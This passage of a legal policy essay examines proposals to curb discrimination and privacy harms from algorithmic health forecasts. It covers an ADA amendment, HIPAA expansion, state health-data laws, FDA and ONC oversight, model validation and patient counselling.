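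These are good arguments about what Congress might have meant, but in *Shell* the Seventh Circuit considered the Dictionary Act and the ADA's purpose and found the wording too clear for either to override. An applicant who sues today would be taking a considerable risk, so an amendment would be more useful than another attempt to persuade the courts.

*Anticipating Disability* proposes an amendment that would protect people from discrimination over an actual or perceived impairment, whether or not it will limit them in the future. This wording might not overturn *Shell*, because a judge could say that the impairment itself must exist now, even if its effects come later. Hoffman's version addresses this problem by referring to impairments that people may "develop".

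### Objections to the amendment

Hoffman anticipated the argument that persuaded the district court in *Darby*, that the law would end up protecting everyone. She replies that the "regarded as" provision already protects anyone whom an employer wrongly thinks is disabled. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, also protects men and white people, and GINA protects everyone from genetic discrimination. A law can give everyone a right against a particular kind of discrimination without giving everyone a winning lawsuit.

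In her reply, Hoffman addresses how many people the law would protect but says less about how many decisions it would affect. Some employers already turn away smokers and obese applicants, who could sue under the amendment. Hoffman treats those rejections as an early sign of the problem, so she seems willing to accept such lawsuits, but Congress would have to decide whether it was too.

The question is harder when a forecast is accurate and the job is dangerous. The bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman and colleagues have raised the possibility that employers could justifiably use accurate forecasts for some purposes. If a crane operator really had a high chance of collapsing within the next year, the employer could reasonably worry about the people below.

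The ADA already has defenses for such cases, and the amendment would leave them in place. BNSF argued that even if its weight limit was discriminatory, it was necessary for the business. The trial court would not accept this defense without a trial because BNSF had not shown that severe obesity posed a great enough risk, and the Seventh Circuit did not need to rule on the point. Under Hoffman's amendment, the dispute would have been over the evidence about sudden collapse, which seems a better thing to argue about than the meaning of "having". Rejecting someone over a forecast of dementia in twenty years would be much harder to defend as a safety measure. Under EEOC guidance, employers should judge whether people are qualified by what they can do at the time, not by speculation about what they may become unable to do.

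The amendment would also give people with a predicted illness less than the ADA gives those who already have a disability. Since 2008, employers have not had to provide reasonable accommodations, or workplace adjustments, for people who qualify only under the "regarded as" provision. A worker with a high risk of heart disease could challenge a dismissal but could not insist on time off for screening or a change from night shifts. The health law scholar Mark Rothstein has instead proposed a fourth category of disability. People in that category could have a right to accommodations unless Congress said otherwise, because the limit applies only to the "regarded as" provision.

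*Anticipating Disability* supports protecting people from dismissal over a predicted disability but has reservations about giving adjustments to people who have no impairment yet. It warns that a right to avoid becoming disabled could reinforce the idea that disability is a tragedy. It is more favourable to adjustments for people who already have an early condition, such as precancerous cells. This distinction would be hard to apply to algorithmic forecasts, which may combine medical findings with shopping data. Hoffman's narrower amendment avoids this difficulty but does little to help people act on a warning, which is the main benefit of having one.

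Hoffman's amendment might not restrict life insurers at all. The ADA exempts ordinary insurance underwriting, in which insurers assess applicants' risks and set prices, as long as insurers follow state law and do not use the exemption to evade the Act. The amendment changes who counts as disabled but leaves this exemption alone. GINA does not bind life insurers either, so they could keep using twenty-year forecasts. The amendment would affect lenders more, since the ADA's rules for private businesses cover banks.

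### Stopping employers from getting the data

Bradley Areheart and Jessica Roberts draw a different lesson from GINA, arguing in a 2019 *Yale Law Journal* article that it has achieved little as a discrimination law and is more valuable as a privacy law because it stops employers from acquiring genetic information. The EEOC's settlements over questions about relatives' illnesses fit this view. A worker can win such a case by showing that the employer asked a forbidden question, without having to prove why the employer later rejected them.

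If Congress applied this approach to algorithmic forecasts, the warehouse applicant would need to prove only that the employer bought her score. She would still have to find out about the purchase, but she would not have to show that the score caused her rejection, which is the hardest part of Hoffman's test. Congress would also need a wider definition than GINA's. Hoffman notes that Areheart and Roberts thought it unclear whether GINA covers even some newer biological measures, such as those based on the microbes in a person's body.

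The ADA already limits how employers get medical information about any worker, healthy or not. In a fact sheet on wearable devices, the EEOC (2024) explained that employers may generally require medical examinations or ask about disability only when this is "job related and consistent with business necessity". Requiring workers to wear a device that records brain activity could count as an examination. But these rules were written for questions and tests, and an employer that buys a score from a broker may never ask the worker anything. Hoffman's disclosure duty would apply to such purchases but require only a notice. A ban on buying the scores would protect people more reliably, and Congress could pass it alongside her amendment, which would deal with employers who obtain forecasts anyway.

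### The law in late 2026

The problem has become more pressing since Hoffman wrote. Brown (2026) argues in *Predictive Health Discrimination* that employers' use of health predictions is growing faster than the law that protects workers. Employers can now use AI to identify the workers most likely to develop disabilities, and may limit those workers' opportunities before the law clearly forbids it. Brown attributes the growth to the prospect of lower insurance costs and higher productivity, the need to accommodate older workers, and the spread of predictive software. She finds that federal and state laws offer little protection against discrimination based on predicted risks rather than actual disabilities, and she calls for reforms to protect workers from discrimination and loss of privacy.

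Brown is especially concerned about older workers. Age is one of the best predictors of disease, so an employer that rejects people with high risk scores will tend to reject older people. Federal law bans age discrimination against workers aged 40 and over, but it may not protect them here. The Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) that an employer does not necessarily discriminate by age when it acts on a factor that merely correlates with age. A worker might have a better case if the model used her date of birth directly.

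By December 2026 Congress had not adopted Hoffman's amendment. In June, Representatives Chris Deluzio and Suzanne Bonamici introduced a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 9402* (2026), that would ban some kinds of employer surveillance and data collection and require employers to disclose others. The House referred it to three committees. The bill is closer to the approach of Areheart and Roberts, and to Hoffman's disclosure duty, than to her ban on discrimination.

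State and local laws on hiring algorithms mostly protect the groups that discrimination law already covers. New York City requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against groups its civil rights law protects, but it did not add people with a predicted illness to those groups.

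California comes closer to what Hoffman wants. *Anticipating Disability* reports that the state's employment rules cover conditions that are "potentially disabling", or that an employer perceives that way. Since October 2025 the state has also had rules that apply its employment discrimination law to automated decisions. A worker with an early condition that does not yet affect her has a good argument under these rules. The warehouse applicant has a weaker one, because the definition refers to someone whom the employer regards as having a condition that may become a disability, and her employer thinks she is only at risk of developing a condition. California courts also apply the ADA's "regarded as" standard to these claims, so her employer could try to use the reasoning in *Shell* against her.

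## Privacy rules, quality checks and counselling

If the law had stopped the data broker from selling the warehouse applicant's score, she would have no need to sue her employer. Hoffman's privacy proposals try to prevent such sales by widening the federal HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules, which govern the disclosure and safe storage of health information and now bind mainly health care providers and insurers.

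### What HIPAA requires and whom it misses

The Privacy Rule took effect in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds "covered entities," which are health plans, clearinghouses that process claims data, and providers that transmit health information electronically for standard transactions such as billing. It also binds their contractors, known as business associates.

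A covered entity generally needs a patient's permission to disclose health information to outsiders. Exceptions include disclosures for treatment, payment, the entity's own operations, law enforcement and public health. Hoffman finds most of these exceptions reasonable, though they mean patients often don't know who has seen their data. Patients can get copies of their records, ask for corrections and request a list of certain disclosures. If unsecured data leaks, the entity must tell the people affected and the health department, and also the media if the leak involves more than 500 residents of a state. The Security Rule, in force since 2005, also requires covered entities to protect electronic records.

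These rules do not apply to data brokers, marketers or social media companies unless they are working for a covered entity. A broker that scores patients for a hospital must comply because it is a business associate, but it does not have to comply when it uses shopping data to score job applicants for an employer. Hoffman warns that such companies could publish a politician's health forecast, or store forecasts carelessly and have them stolen by hackers.

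### Hoffman's three changes

Hoffman would first replace the definition of "covered entity" with one modelled on a Texas privacy statute. The Texas definition covers anyone who, for gain or not, engages in collecting, analyzing, storing or transmitting protected health information. It explicitly includes schools, researchers and people who maintain websites. It also covers anyone who "comes into possession of protected health information", which is wider than the proposal Hoffman describes in her essay for general readers, where the rule applies to anyone who handles health information for business purposes. Congress would probably want to keep the business-purposes limit, because without it the rules could apply to someone who finds a neighbour's misdelivered medical letter.

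The Texas wording is not enough by itself, because it applies only to people who hold health information. Federal law now counts information as health information only if it comes from or goes to a listed body, such as a provider, insurer, employer or school. A score that a broker calculates from grocery purchases and sells to a marketer therefore does not count. Hoffman's second change would remove the list and cover any recorded information about a person's past, present or future health, "including health predictions". Removing the list matters more than adding predictions, because the current definition already mentions future health.

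Together, these two changes would require the broker to get the applicant's consent before selling her forecast to an employer. The broker would also have to tell her, if she asked, who it had disclosed her information to, and meet the Security Rule's standards for storing it.

Hoffman accepts that brokers could still gather much of their data, such as Facebook posts, loyalty card records and voter registrations. Hospitals could still hire brokers to make forecasts for treatment, payment or operations without asking patients.

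Consent would also protect job applicants less than it seems to. An employer could ask every applicant to sign a permission form, and someone who needs the job would find it hard to refuse. The list of disclosures would not help that applicant much, because the existing rule leaves out disclosures the person authorized. HIPAA also excludes employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer, so Congress would have to decide whether a purchased score in a personnel file should lose its protection. The changes would offer more protection against sales made to marketers and lenders without people's knowledge.

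The third change is a private right of action, which would let people sue under HIPAA over privacy breaches. Only the health department and state attorneys general can enforce the rules now, and Hoffman argues that their budgets are too small for the job. The rules also do not compensate people harmed by a breach.

Even with a right to sue, plaintiffs would still have to prove harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people could not seek damages in federal court over misleading credit files that TransUnion had never sent to anyone. A person whose health score sat in a broker's poorly protected database might fail for the same reason. Alleging disclosure may not be enough either. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients' Suit Over Google Data Sharing* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Missouri ruled against patients who said a company running medical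 portals had passed their health information to Google, because they had not shown a concrete injury.

Other suits have been allowed to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that an online pharmacy customer may pursue a similar complaint under California's wiretapping law. Illinois has a special statute protecting genetic data, and Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics User Can Proceed With Genetic Privacy Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge let a DNA testing customer sue under it over online trackers. The statute would not help someone whose health forecast was based on her shopping data, so genetic exceptionalism persists in privacy law as well as in discrimination law.

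### Terry's objection and the laws that bypass HIPAA

In his Jotwell review, Nicolas Terry agreed with most of the article but disagreed with Hoffman on this point. He was "unconvinced that HIPAA can be usefully extended much beyond its current scope" and thought that regulators of health care AI should "go big or go home". He accepted that people would call him politically naive.

Terry doesn't explain his reasons in his review, but Hoffman's own concessions support him. HIPAA was written on the assumption that a clinic has good reason to collect a patient's information, and it mainly controls where that information goes next. A broker has no patient to treat, so it is more useful to ask whether it should collect the data or make the forecast at all. Hoffman's proposed changes would do little to limit collection.

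The Washington State Legislature wrote the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) for health data outside HIPAA. The law protects information that identifies a consumer's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status". This includes health data "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by means such as algorithms or machine learning. A dementia score based on grocery purchases fits this wording well.

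The act also controls more of what a broker does. According to Privacy + Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023), a company needs opt-in consent to collect, use or disclose health data unless it needs the data to provide a product the consumer requested. It needs separate consent to share the data, even with its own affiliates. To sell the data, it needs a signed authorization that names the buyer and expires after a year. The act exempts data that HIPAA protects, as Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025) notes, so it covers health data outside HIPAA and leaves hospitals under the federal rules.

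People can also sue under the act. IRMI's *Washington My Health My Data Act Definitions* explains that any violation also breaches the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce. But that law requires private plaintiffs to show an injury to business or property. Someone whose only harm was being frightened by an advertisement for memory products would probably lose, although distress is one of the harms that worried Hoffman most.

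The first major suit under the act was filed on 10 February 2025, according to Proskauer's *My Health, My Dollar* (2025). The plaintiff accused Amazon of collecting biometric data and locations that could reveal visits to health services. Amazon denied the claim and told News From The States that it bars app publishers from sending it such data and discards any that arrives by mistake. In May 2025, lawyers were still waiting for a court to interpret the act for the first time, according to Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025). Because the suit concerns tracking, it may not settle how the act applies to forecasts.

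The act has a serious gap for Hoffman's main subject, because the Washington State Legislature excluded anyone "acting in an employment context" from the definition of a consumer. The warehouse applicant could argue that she was an ordinary shopper when the broker collected her data and built the score. The employer would reply that it dealt with her only as an applicant.

Few states have gone as far. Nevada passed a similar law in 2023 but gave individuals no right to sue. New York's legislature approved a health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. California has concentrated on data brokers. Its Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers are due to start processing these requests in August 2026. The law helps only people who know that brokers hold data about them and who submit a request.

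The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices to protect health data. GoodRx, a drug discount company, paid $1.5 million in 2023 to settle charges that it had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others for advertising after promising not to. In a December 2024 case closer to Hoffman's concern, the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, of selling inferences about people's medical decisions that it drew from the movements of their phones. The agency can therefore act against the misuse of inferred health data without a change to HIPAA, but it has to bring cases one company at a time, and individuals can't sue under the statute it enforces.

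In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including health information, to foreign adversaries and companies they control, but the law does not stop sales to American employers. A bill that Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in November 2025 is closer to Hoffman's proposal because it would create privacy and security rules for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, such as data from apps and wearable devices.

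### Why Hoffman doubted that the FDA would check long-range forecasts

Privacy law can keep an inaccurate forecast from spreading, but it can't make the forecast accurate. Two federal agencies share responsibility for the accuracy of genetic tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over the tests, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services oversees the laboratories. Algorithms don't need a laboratory, so only the FDA is left to check their accuracy.

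The FDA regulates medical devices, including software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2018 it cleared one program that warns hospitals when a patient's vital signs suggest imminent danger, and another that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Hoffman thought a forecast of illness decades away might seem too different from these products to attract the agency's attention. It might seem more like a doctor's judgment, and the FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine.

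The FDA's power also depends on a product's medical purpose. Hoffman concluded that the agency had no jurisdiction over a marketer who predicts dementia to sell memory pills or an employer who predicts it to reject applicants, because neither is using a medical device. Such marketers and employers, who are the most likely to misuse a forecast, can therefore use one that no regulator has examined.

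Congress had already limited the FDA's authority over doctors' software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyze medical images or signals from the body, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision rather than dictate it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

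In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk score for a particular disease as too specific to meet the third condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the FDA dropped this statement from the 2026 version without saying that risk scores now meet it. Instead, the FDA lists some scores, mainly one that predicts future heart disease, for which it does not intend to enforce the device rules if they meet the other conditions. The table applies the guidance, and Hoffman's point about non-medical users, to several kinds of forecast.

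| Forecast | Likely position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future heart disease, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, shown to a doctor | No enforcement |
| The same, but for the next 24 hours | FDA oversight, because the doctor has little time to check it |
| The same, with genetic variants of unproven relevance | FDA oversight |
| Heart disease, from a photograph of the retina | FDA oversight, because the software analyzes an image |
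| Any disease, with advice shown directly to patients | Still a device, under separate FDA policies |
| Any disease, for an employer choosing staff | Outside the FDA's power |

Hoffman's prediction is now close to being policy, at least for doctors' tools that use ordinary records. The FDA scrutinizes tools that predict an imminent heart attack, but may not scrutinize those that predict one in ten years. This distinction is sensible because a doctor with weeks to think can question a score, but the doctor can check only what the developer explains. A model such as Delphi-2M, which uses diagnoses and habits, might qualify for the lighter treatment if its developer described the data and testing clearly enough. It is doubtful, though, that any description would let a doctor review how a neural network weighed forty years of illness.

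Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that there has been no fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the earlier policy remains. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Akin's view is more convincing for long-range forecasts, because the FDA has relaxed its policy on heart risk scores. But the guidance is not binding, and the FDA could reverse it. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency is working on a new framework for AI.

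A second set of federal rules is also shrinking. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for electronic records. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, sometimes called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

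ONC finalized the removal of these duties on 26 October 2026. It had first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end dropped 14, but it still removed the model card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC proposed removing the cards because nobody had demonstrated their clinical usefulness. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the rule's effective dates at the end of December 2026 and the start of January 2027.

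The model cards gave hospitals information to compare tools before buying. They didn't test quality, because a developer could disclose a weak result and still sell the tool. Without the cards, hospitals will have to ask for the same information in their contracts, which a large hospital system can do more easily than a small clinic.

### Testing a model on new patients

Hoffman endorses stricter oversight, starting from five principles that a panel of seventeen experts proposed in 2016. The panel wanted scientists to share data for building and testing models, and to publish their validation methods so that others could repeat them. It asked for assessments of risks and benefits to society as well as to individuals. It also called for self-regulation and certification, and for training doctors and nurses in predictive models.

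Hoffman considers several outside bodies that could handle certification, including FDA-supervised certifiers, independent review boards like those that approve medical research, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. She doesn't choose among them but insists that the examiners understand validation, because a developer can pick a test that makes its model look better than it is.

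Two common tests reuse the original data. In cross-validation, researchers might divide their records into ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested the model on every part, then average the errors. In bootstrapping, they draw n patients at random from a set of n records, returning each one before the next draw. Some patients appear several times in the new set and others not at all. The researchers can train the model on the new set and test it on the patients left out. Each patient's chance of being left out is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% when n is large.

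Both methods are good at detecting overfitting, but they can't detect a flaw that affects all the records, such as unrecorded depression, because the test data have the same flaw.

Hoffman therefore gives more weight to external validation, which means testing a model on people and places that were not in the data used to build it. She wants developers to do this with real patients at several institutions, under the conditions in which doctors will use the model. Delphi-2M's test on Danish records partly meets this standard because the population was new, but the researchers used stored records and did not test the model in clinics. Regulators could not wait twenty years for a trial of twenty-year forecasts, so they would have to accept tests on old records, along with regular checks on whether the short-range predictions are still accurate.

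Certification would work best where the buyer cares about accuracy. A hospital could refuse to use an uncertified model, and insurers could refuse to pay for one. An employer or marketer has less reason to insist on certification, because a crude score may still save it money on average.

### Counselling and professional guidelines

Doctors imposed some limits on genetic testing without waiting for legislators. The American Society of Breast Surgeons, for example, has advised its members on when to test for hereditary breast cancer and what the tests can miss, and the American Society of Human Genetics has issued advice on testing children. Clinicians also usually counsel patients before a test to help them decide whether they want to know the result. By 2019 the United States had over 4,000 certified genetic counsellors.

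Hoffman wants doctors to treat algorithmic forecasts with the same practices used in genetic testing. Doctors would learn how uncertain long-range predictions are and would counsel patients before disclosing troubling ones. Professional bodies would advise doctors on when to use a forecast and how far to rely on it. They might advise against some predictions about children, and set out what a doctor should and shouldn't do when a model flags a patient as at risk of suicide or opioid addiction.

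Evidence from genetics gives this proposal some support, because participants in the REVEAL study coped well after a trained professional explained their results. But patients receive genetic counselling before they give a blood sample. A hospital's software could score every patient overnight, so the forecast would already be in the record by the time a doctor offered counselling. Federal rules against "information blocking" also generally forbid providers to delay patients' access to their electronic records, so a patient might read the score online before any counselling. To give patients a real choice, hospitals would have to ask them before running the model, at least for diseases that nobody can prevent.

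It is also unclear who would do the counselling. Hoffman remarked in her 2019 essay that there were no "AI counselors". A genetic counsellor typically discusses one family's risk of a few conditions, while Delphi-2M covers more than a thousand. Doctors could not discuss them all, so they would need rules about which forecasts are worth raising.

Hoffman admits that medical practices do not always follow guidelines effectively or consistently, though patients often do better when practices follow them. She gives an even less encouraging example of self-regulation from the technology industry, where Google announced an outside AI ethics council in March 2019 and scrapped it within days, after protests over some of its members.

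Health care bodies have since taken a step toward what Hoffman recommends. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance for hospitals on staff training, bias checks and continued monitoring of AI tools after installation. The guidance covers AI in general and has little on whether a healthy person should receive a prediction of future illness.

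Cardiologists have gone further for a single disease. The American Heart Association's PREVENT calculator, released in 2023, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years and, for younger adults, over thirty. Since 2025, the association and the American College of Cardiology have had a joint guideline on how doctors should use the ten-year figure when deciding whether to prescribe drugs for mildly raised blood pressure. This is close to what Hoffman asked for, but cardiologists had an easier task than most because they have a cheap treatment to offer. Doctors have no such treatment for patients forecast to develop dementia, so specialists writing a guideline for that disease would first have to decide whether doctors should make the forecast at all.
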